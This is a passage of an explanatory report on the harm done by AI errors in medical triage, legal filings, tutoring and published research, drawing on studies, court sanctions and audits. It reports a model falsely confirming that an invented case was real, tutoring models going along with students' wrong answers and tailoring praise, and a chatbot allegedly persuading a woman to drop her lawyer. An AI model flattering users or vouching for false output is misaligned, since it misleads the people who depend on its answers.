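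Format can also push the result the other way. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter, but in every trial when they wrote freely. The models produced a new answer for each format, however, so some of the differences may reflect changes in the advice itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which got one of the same four basic vignettes wrong in the original data.

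The 52% figure therefore comes from testing one product in one week of January 2026, on two conditions and with one answer format. It shows that a widely used product could give dangerous advice in a plausible case, but not how often it does. Other tests suggest that results vary by field. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised emergencies well but had more trouble telling cases that needed a routine appointment from those suitable for home observation.

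The models' stated confidence was little help in finding the errors. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it chose the right level and 76% when it didn't. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence each time.

### False alarms and other people's remarks

ChatGPT Health made the opposite mistake more often, giving overly urgent advice in 65% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home. The rate was 34% when it had findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, but 95% when it had only symptoms and history. Most people at home don't have laboratory results, so the rate for them may be closer to 95%.

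A needless visit usually does less harm than a missed emergency, but it takes time and money and can delay care for sicker patients. People who receive many false alarms may also start to ignore them. Whether it is worth causing more needless visits to miss fewer emergencies depends on how the harms of the two errors compare and on what share of users have emergencies.

Remarks by family or friends playing down the symptoms also affected the advice. In vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the prompt included such a remark, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Of the 40 shifts in total, 21 were towards less urgent care. The remarks had no significant effect in the clearer cases.

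### Crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in 224 responses across seven scenarios. In one scenario, the crisis-line alert appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal clinical details, such as laboratory values, that were unrelated to the patient's risk of suicide.

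In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a senior author describes the alerts as inverted because they appeared more reliably for people at lower risk. The data in the supplement support that description less strongly. Alerts appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to people who had identified a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) to people who had not. Nearly all of the second group came from a single scenario. The alerts were clearly unreliable, and a missing alert in such a case could be as serious as any error in medicine.

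### Biased recommendations

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. *EQUITRIAGE*, a 2026 audit, notes that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. Omar's team repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models suggested advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and suggested no further tests more often for low-income patients.

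The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for a reference group. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

The clinical details were the same for every background, so medical need can't explain these differences. But the comparison doesn't show who received the wrong advice. Poorer patients may have missed scans they needed (an error of omission), or richer patients may have got scans they didn't need (an error of commission). The two errors would have different consequences.

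*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports on a newer study by Jarrett and colleagues that judged models' answers by what later happened to real patients. The researchers took emergency records from two US hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, where only one later got worse. They asked models which patient to see first, then added a detail to the record of the one who would deteriorate. They ran 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail.

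Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department led models to switch to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. This information could be legitimately relevant, since someone who visits often may be less likely to have an emergency on any given visit. The researchers therefore compared neutral and stigmatising descriptions of the same facts. The stigmatising wording caused more of these errors every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

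Adding race, language or insurance status did not consistently cause harmful shifts. Earlier studies had found such effects, including a 2024 study of GPT-4 that Alexander mentions. The newer result may differ because the models are better, or because it is based on real outcomes instead of differences between answers. The test was also narrow, using only two hospitals and pairs of patients, and the results varied a lot between models.

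Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender either, but their test was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of the more urgent clear cases when the patient was Black and 14.3% when the patient was white. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the results are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage that white patients had. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

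These findings suggest that hospitals should check how a model responds to the wording of their records, as well as to patients' race and gender. Otherwise, a label that a staff member entered years ago could lower a patient's priority at every later visit.

### A documented injury

The man who ate sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT spent three weeks in hospital. Although he recovered, this would count as at least moderate harm under the World Health Organization's definitions. Doctors could reconstruct a path from the answer to the injury, but the case can't show how common such injuries are, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm.

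His doctors had an unusual poisoning to explain, and he could tell them where he got the idea. Harm from an omission is much harder to trace. If a chatbot fails to suggest a test and the patient learns a year later that they have cancer, neither the patient nor the doctor is likely to connect the two. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so published cases are probably misleading about which errors do the most damage.

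### Benefits of medical AI

Doctors also make errors without AI, and AI tools can prevent some of them. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 practising generalists write plans for six NOHARM cases each. For two cases, the doctors could use only conventional resources such as web searches and reference works. For another two they also had GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything they liked. AI assistance significantly improved their plans.

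Doctors who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did. The doctors and the assistant tended to miss different things, which makes a second opinion valuable. The study measured only written plans, so it couldn't show whether patients would have been healthier.

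AI can also help with diagnosis. Wu and colleagues write that systems where one model reviews or combines the work of others can improve diagnostic reasoning. They cite *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), which presents Microsoft's MAI-DxO system. But better diagnoses prevent harm only if the right treatment follows. In some of the ketoacidosis responses, ChatGPT Health named the condition and still told the patient to wait.

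The evidence on medical AI tools for the public is mixed. Cotte and colleagues found that an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, according to Xi's (2026) summary on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. But in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than people without them. Many symptom checkers ask a fixed series of questions, which may help because the chatbot users in the trial often left out important symptoms.

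Field studies can show whether a tool works with real patients and busy staff. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool that checked clinicians' decisions during visits and alerted them to possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool across 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

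The clinician made the first decision, and AI Consult alerted them only when it found a possible problem, so it could catch omissions without replacing their judgment. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and a study would need to be very large to detect the few who were spared a serious injury.

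## How much harm do errors do in legal work?

In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. When a lawyer cites an earlier court decision, the opposing lawyer can look it up in minutes and gains an advantage if it doesn't exist. Private legal advice has no such check. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the deadline for a claim has passed, the tenant probably won't sue, so no opponent or judge will see the advice. A badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble for years, because people seldom test a clause until they disagree about it. Most of the evidence on AI errors in law therefore comes from court filings.

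Even in court, some errors are much easier to find than others. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, separates four kinds:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free online lookup |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A real case that a later court has overturned | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
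| A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

An opponent has good reason to expose the first three. The fourth helps the opponent, who has no reason to mention it.

Lawyers don't always fix errors about real cases, even after someone points them out. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with invented quotations from real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

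Evidence can be harder to check than case law. In an English case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A case-law database can't show whether such a statement reflects what the victim felt. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but said that no officer should prepare a witness statement this way.

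### *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*

In 2021, Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers for $12 million over control of the family's winery in Oregon. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, represented her side for free. He had no Oregon licence, so Timothy Murphy joined the case as local counsel.

According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, which draws on both of the judge's penalty orders, Couvrette's side filed a motion in January 2025 citing two cases that didn't exist. Its next brief, on 4 April, cited seven more. That same day, the brothers' lawyers pointed out the two in the motion and suggested that AI had invented them. On 2 May, Couvrette's side filed a third brief containing invented quotations and six more invented cases.

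Nobody has established who used AI on the briefs, which tool they used, or what they entered. The judge, Mark Clarke, cited evidence that Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft them, and neither she nor Brigandi explained what had happened. Brigandi later told the court that he had never used AI. He was responsible for checking the briefs whether or not he had. Murphy only skimmed the first one, three days after it was filed. The opponents were the first people known to have looked up the citations.

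Brigandi then filed amended briefs that left out the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. In December 2025, he struck out the briefs and dismissed the claims "with prejudice", meaning that Couvrette's side can't bring them again. He also fined Brigandi $15,500, made up of $500 for each of the 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. In March 2026, he ordered the two lawyers to pay $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees, 85% from Brigandi and 15% from Murphy, which brought the total with the fine to $110,204.38. The plaintiffs have appealed against later rulings in the case.

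In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case of this kind, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The Oregon total is 22 times as high, but most of it is compensation for the opponents, which the *Mata* penalty did not include. The Oregon fines alone are about three times as high as those in *Mata*.

Clarke's reason for adding the fees was that a lawyer who faces only a fixed fine per fake case can decide that the time saved is worth the risk. Suppose checking a brief would take three hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Skipping the check saves $900, which is more than the $500 fine for one invented case, so the lawyer gains even if certain to be caught.

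### Who bears the harm

The same error hurt several parties in different ways:

| Who | Harm in *Couvrette* |
|---|---|
| The client's side | Lost claims for $12 million without a ruling on their merits |
| The opponents | Spent $94,704 on legal fees that the judge then charged to the lawyers |
| The court | Spent time on false authorities, a hearing and two penalty orders |
| The lawyers | Owe $110,204, and the judge sent his December order to the Oregon State Bar |

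The rows can't be added together, because the lawyers take on the opponents' loss when they pay the fees, and the brothers gained as much from the dismissal as Couvrette's side lost. The dismissal may still have been the largest item. If the claims had even a 1% chance of winning the full $12 million, they were worth $120,000, more than everything the lawyers had to pay.

Most of these penalties depended on what the lawyers did after the error was discovered. In another Oregon case, a firm that had filed two invented citations promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the court, according to WSBA's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). A detected error can therefore do little harm if someone corrects it quickly.

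Opponents still have to pay for the extra work unless a court orders otherwise. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered a party's lawyers to pay $8,044.25 to cover their opponent's costs of responding to a brief that cited fabricated authority and to a follow-up order about it. The court chose fees instead of a fine because fees compensate the person harmed. The opponent would have spent some of that money answering the brief anyway, so the award is an upper estimate of what the fabrication cost.

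Judges and their staff also have to search for the nonexistent cases, which leaves less time for other people's lawsuits, and fines don't restore that time. Ankur Doshi of the Oregon State Bar described this extra work to OPB in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

### How many cases there are

The most widely used count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It covers court decisions that discuss AI use and find, or imply, that a party relied on invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, and Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

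The legal data company Vaquill counted the American entries in the database on 12 October. Of the 1,492 entries, people representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Only 158 of the lawyers' entries included a sum of more than a dollar, and the median of those sums was $3,000. The penalty in *Couvrette* was the largest American one in the database, so it is not typical.

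An analysis of 114 cases, published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that the lawyers involved were overwhelmingly from solo or small firms. Such firms may have fewer people to check a brief, but the analysis can't show that they make more errors per filing.

Charlotin's database can't show this either, because nobody knows how many filings are written with AI, or how many invented cases neither the opponent nor the judge notices. A thousand bad filings would be 10% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.01% of 10 million. The 59% share also doesn't mean that people without lawyers are more careless, since they might use AI more or face opponents who check more often.

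The database also mixes serious cases with minor ones. Some entries record only a warning, and a few involve unconfirmed AI use. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to search. Counts in Britain vary with the definition of a case. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone, according to Bot Mutiny.

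The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth as of late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

A delay in recording cases may explain part of the fall. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must therefore have added about 230 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Better models could also replace invented cases with subtler errors that judges are less likely to notice.

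### Lawyers who trusted the tool

In *Mata*, one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and it answered that it was. A model that has produced a plausible false citation can also falsely confirm that the case is real. The judge didn't accept that Schwartz had made an innocent mistake, because his explanations of when and why he had asked ChatGPT contradicted each other.

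A lawyer has better grounds for trusting an established legal research service. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in January 2026, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin case that didn't exist. The citation came from Bloomberg Law. Charlotin records that the judge attributed the error to reliance on that service, found no recklessness or bad faith, and refused to impose a penalty.

Other lawyers have had less success with this defence. On 28 and 29 April 2026, three American courts imposed penalties of between $1,001 and $2,500 on lawyers whose filings cited invented cases. Charlotin names a LexisNexis or CoCounsel product as the tool used in each. In *Farris*, another case involving CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company provides the tool.

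A ban on AI doesn't remove the problem if staff don't recognise AI output. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* describes a lawyer who told the court that his office prohibited AI for research and drafting. The office had nonetheless used AI to outline the arguments in his brief. When his staff found few supporting cases on the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, they turned to ordinary search engines and found what looked like legitimate legal analysis. The lack of cases should have been a warning, because legal databases should contain little support for an argument that a model has invented.

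### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research tools use retrieval to ground their answers in real cases. *Hallucination Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that leading tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. The rates include answers that misdescribed a real source as well as false answers, so they are not rates of invented cases. The tests date from 2024, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

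By October 2025, ChatGPT had scored 80% on a legal research test run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, while human lawyers had scored 71%. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* argues that the remaining errors are more dangerous because people have stopped checking. That is plausible, but the test scores can't establish it because the test didn't measure whether lawyers check the answers they use.

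A newer evaluation, from 2026, covered whole briefs. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built it from real American court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator can catch the last of these errors, but a needless concession can lose the client the case even if every citation in the brief is correct.

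Even if each citation has only an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of briefs with 20 citations will contain at least one bad one. Checking that all 20 cases exist might take an hour at three minutes each, and reading them to see whether they support the argument takes much longer.

### What AI saves

Lawyers use these tools because they often help. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the retrieval-based legal tool Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on most tasks, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations. Those using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI.

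Gains of this size can leave time for checking. Suppose a brief that cites 20 cases normally takes four hours, and AI raises productivity by 50%. The draft then takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes to confirm that the cases exist. A lawyer who also has to read several unfamiliar cases could use up the rest of that time. The trial tested 2024 models with students, so experienced lawyers using current tools may see quite different results.

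### Errors in judges' orders

A false citation in a brief does limited damage if the judge notices it, but one in the judge's own order may already have helped decide the case. The losing side usually has to appeal to undo the decision, which takes money and time, and a person without a lawyer may not know that the order is wrong.

In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case, *Payne v. State*, because of two invented cases and two misdescribed ones, and sent the case back. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as using AI. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court. The error came to light on appeal, but the parties then had to argue the matter again.

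Arbitrators, who decide disputes outside the ordinary courts, can make the same mistake. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that had relied on five legal authorities that didn't exist. India's Supreme Court is looking into a similar allegation about an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai. A company director's lawyer says most of the judgments cited in one of the tribunal's orders can't be found.

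Charlotin's entries can't show how common such errors are in judgments. The usual check is weaker there, because lawyers expect to look up their opponents' citations but may assume that a judge's are sound. A false statement of law in a published judgment can also mislead later readers, because the judgment is real and anyone who looks it up will find it.

### People without a lawyer

Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer, so it is often fair to compare an AI tool with no advice at all. Zhong, a software manager who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, brought lawsuits with his son and has had some early success. He told Law360 Pulse in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that AI was "a game changer" for people like him.

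More people are now going to federal court without lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a study of 4.5 million federal civil cases, found that the share brought by people without lawyers stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Decoder. That was 41,490 cases, nearly double the average before AI. The rise is concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, according to the study's abstract, posted on Spill. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share flagged as AI-written rose from almost zero to more than 18%. This is consistent with AI having caused much of the increase, although AI detectors make mistakes and other causes may have contributed.

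eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that these litigants are no more likely to win than before. AI may still have helped them, because if the number of cases doubles and the success rate stays the same, twice as many people win. But twice as many also lose, and each failed case burdens the other side and the court. The new cases might also be weaker on average, in which case a steady success rate could hide some help from AI. The courts clearly have more work, since activity in the first six months of these cases has risen by 158% per court.

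Judges often treat people without lawyers more gently. New York's state courts haven't been imposing big fines on non-lawyers for fake citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). But the largest penalty on a self-represented litigant was more than $66,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that invented material is often only one factor, because many of those fined also have a history of abusive lawsuits.

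For most people, losing the argument matters more than a fine, but the same kind of error doesn't always lead to that loss. In April 2026, an Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented woman's points as abandoned because she hadn't supported them with valid authority. Three months earlier, a Texas appeals court had found that nearly all the cases cited in a self-represented person's supplemental brief appeared to be fictitious, but it considered the merits anyway and added a warning.

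Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers a free citation lookup that would have caught many of these errors. The lookup helps less when the cited case is real but doesn't support the argument, because a person without legal training may read the decision and still not see the problem.

AI can also lead people to give up a lawyer they already have. An insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. If that is true, she could otherwise have relied on a lawyer who knew her case.

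## How much harm do errors do in education and research?

A student usually knows too little about a subject to spot a mistake in an explanation, and has no opponent looking for it, as a litigant does. A single bad explanation normally does little damage, because the next lesson, a textbook or a marked exercise can correct it. But if nothing contradicts it, the student may carry the mistake into later topics. A child who has learned a wrong rule for adding fractions will make mistakes in algebra, and the teacher may not see why.

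The harm is harder to undo when a teacher or an institution acts on the output. From easiest to hardest to undo, the main uses are roughly:

| Use | Example of an error | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A quiz marks a right answer wrong | The student checks the answer and moves on |
| Tutoring | A chatbot teaches a wrong rule | Someone has to notice the misunderstanding and reteach the topic |
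| Lesson planning | A worksheet contains the wrong rule | The teacher has to correct a whole class |
| Grading | A model marks an essay too low | The student has to appeal, often before a deadline |
| Admissions | A model ranks an applicant too low | Often nothing can, because someone else has the place and the applicant never learns why |

The order isn't fixed. A wrong mark on weekly homework matters less than a nursing student's false belief about doses.

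### Mistakes a tutor can make

*EduWild* (2026), a study of classroom chatbots set up by teachers, defines two kinds of error in responding to students' work. In a "missed error", the chatbot overlooks or confirms a mistake, for example by praising a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54. In a "false error", it marks correct work as wrong, such as a valid proof that differs from the model answer. Students may notice a false error because they had a reason for their answer, but a missed error fits what they already believe, so nothing prompts them to check.

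*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, makes a similar distinction. Most students should quickly see the problem if the feedback rejects "€0.30" because the expected answer was "30 cents". They are less likely to notice a convincing but wrong explanation of a statistical concept.

Models may also go along with a student's mistake. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes an experiment in which five models helped simulated students check their work. The models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one. A tutor that behaves this way is least reliable for students who have made a mistake and need it corrected.

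Newer models seem to have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but they tailor praise to the user's preferences more than older models did. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) showed this by retesting 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

A good tutoring system can have a very low error rate. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a UK trial in which human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, before students saw them. The tutors flagged no harmful content and five factual errors, though they may have missed others. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3. At that rate, if errors are independent, a student who reads 200 unchecked messages has about a 24% chance of seeing at least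 one error. A student using a chatbot at home has no tutor to catch it.

### How many errors learners notice

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues programmed a statistics chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics people were learning. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with access to the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with any reply by pressing a button under it, and earned a small bonus for doing so.

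According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from Li's university, Stevens, participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

The gap of about 35 points is probably larger than everyday errors would cause, because each planted error concerned the topic the learner was practising. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It measured accuracy on practice problems, which can't show how long the false beliefs lasted. Some participants may also have noticed errors without reporting them.

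Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which helps little when the topic is new to them. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. Women and people who knew less about the subject had larger drops in accuracy. A chatbot can therefore harm some users more than others, even if its error rate is the same for all of them. Li suggests saving such chatbots for later in a course, after students have learned the basics.

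Another experiment seems to point the other way. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners working on twelve maths problems to receive feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none, but they also took longer and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and engaged more deeply with the problems as a result.

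Learners soon notice when feedback is always wrong, but not when an accurate tutor makes occasional mistakes, so Li's experiment is probably closer to ordinary use. In Steinbach's experiment, the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly, so errors don't reliably help people learn.

Students are better at finding errors when they know there are some to find. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 power engineering students who looked for three errors that ChatGPT o1 had made by itself in a homework-style problem. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 out of 90, or 56%. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and didn't know what to do next. Solving a problem independently is a good check only if the student doesn't make the same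 mistake as the model.

### Lesson plans and biased grades

Teachers can catch errors their students would miss, but only if they read the material closely. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes two experiments. In England, AI reduced the time teachers spent preparing lessons, with no detectable loss of quality. In Türkiye, teachers mostly used an AI tool to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students lost motivation and confidence, although nobody had told them AI was involved. Test scores didn't change significantly overall, but they fell among students of lower-performing teachers. The experiment can't show whether errors in the materials contributed to these declines.

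AI grading can also be biased. The survey *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples and changed only the description of the 13- or 14-year-old who had supposedly written them. The scores varied with the student's race, family income and type of school, but the effects were subtle and the model is now very old. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) cites a later study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language.

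As with résumés, removing the name from an essay may not prevent bias. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research showing that models can infer a student's identity from the writing itself, and that they favour standard academic English over the varieties many multilingual students use. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests whether style alone changes grades in maths, programming and essays. It may be fair to mark style in an essay, but informal English does not make a proof less correct.

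Even a small bias matters if it is consistent. Suppose a grader's marks are typically off by 5 points in either direction, at random. Over 25 assignments, these errors mostly cancel out, and the student's average will typically be off by about 1 point. If the grader also takes off 2 points each time because of the student's dialect, that lowers the average by 2 points, however many assignments there are. An appeal against any single mark would probably fail, because 2 points is well within the normal variation.

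### When correct answers reduce learning

Even a chatbot that never made a mistake could leave students worse prepared if they let it do work that would have taught them something. In a study of Turkish high school students (Bastani et al., 2025), those who had ChatGPT during maths practice solved 48% more problems than those without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. A third group, whose version gave hints and withheld answers, solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI and did better on the test than the group with ordinary ChatGPT. The ordinary version also made maths mistakes, which may explain part of that group's lower test scores.

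Walker and colleagues describe other evidence of the same effect from a maths platform in the United States. Some of its problems are text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, and others involve graphs. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse in supervised tests on text problems relative to graph problems.

But using AI doesn't always reduce learning. In two experiments, American college students who studied unfamiliar material with general-purpose chatbots did better on later tests taken without AI. In another experiment, students who immediately received the right answer and an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. The results for Bastani's hint-based chatbot would suggest the opposite, so withholding answers is not a dependable remedy.

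### How thin the evidence is

By the end of June 2026, Walker and colleagues had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 (3%) met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since their previous review, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, 97 reached human reviewers and 32 passed.

Twenty-eight of those 32 studied tools that students use, but only five of the 28 took place in American schools. Most of the new studies were in higher education, and the longest follow-ups on learning gains that the review describes lasted about a week. The review finds that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. Its findings are about the effect of using AI at all, so they provide little evidence of how much harm wrong answers do.

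Summaries that pool many studies may give a false sense of certainty. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 such summaries of AI in education, all of which had found benefits. The audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), however, the economist David Deming finds "some cause for optimism" after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials.

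School districts have had to set rules before better evidence was available. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that in September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These decisions don't show that AI had harmed students in either city.

### Invented references in published research

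Researchers can also miss errors in their own field. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, says that an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary he was writing. He missed it in several rounds of checking, but a journal editor questioned it.

Topaz then led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one invented reference, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the total as 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The detection system's precision was 91%, so roughly one in 11 of the references it flagged may be a false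 alarm.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, arrived at a far higher estimate. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in academic databases. Some real references never match, for instance because of formatting problems, so they took the rate before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. If the trend up to August 2025 continued to the end of the year, four large collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. By August, the shares were:

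| Collection | Main content | Estimated share of references that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Drafts in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Drafts in physics, maths and computing | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Drafts in biology | 0.21% |

Both teams studied PubMed Central, so their results should be comparable. Topaz's team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to HealthDay. If those papers had about 51 references each, as in Zhao's sample, then 0.01% of references were invented, about one twenty-seventh of Zhao's estimate.

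Topaz's figure is probably much too low. His audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. His team also didn't measure how many invented references its system missed. Zhao's method could give too high a figure if something besides AI made references harder to match after 2022. But both audits found a trend in the same direction, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use.

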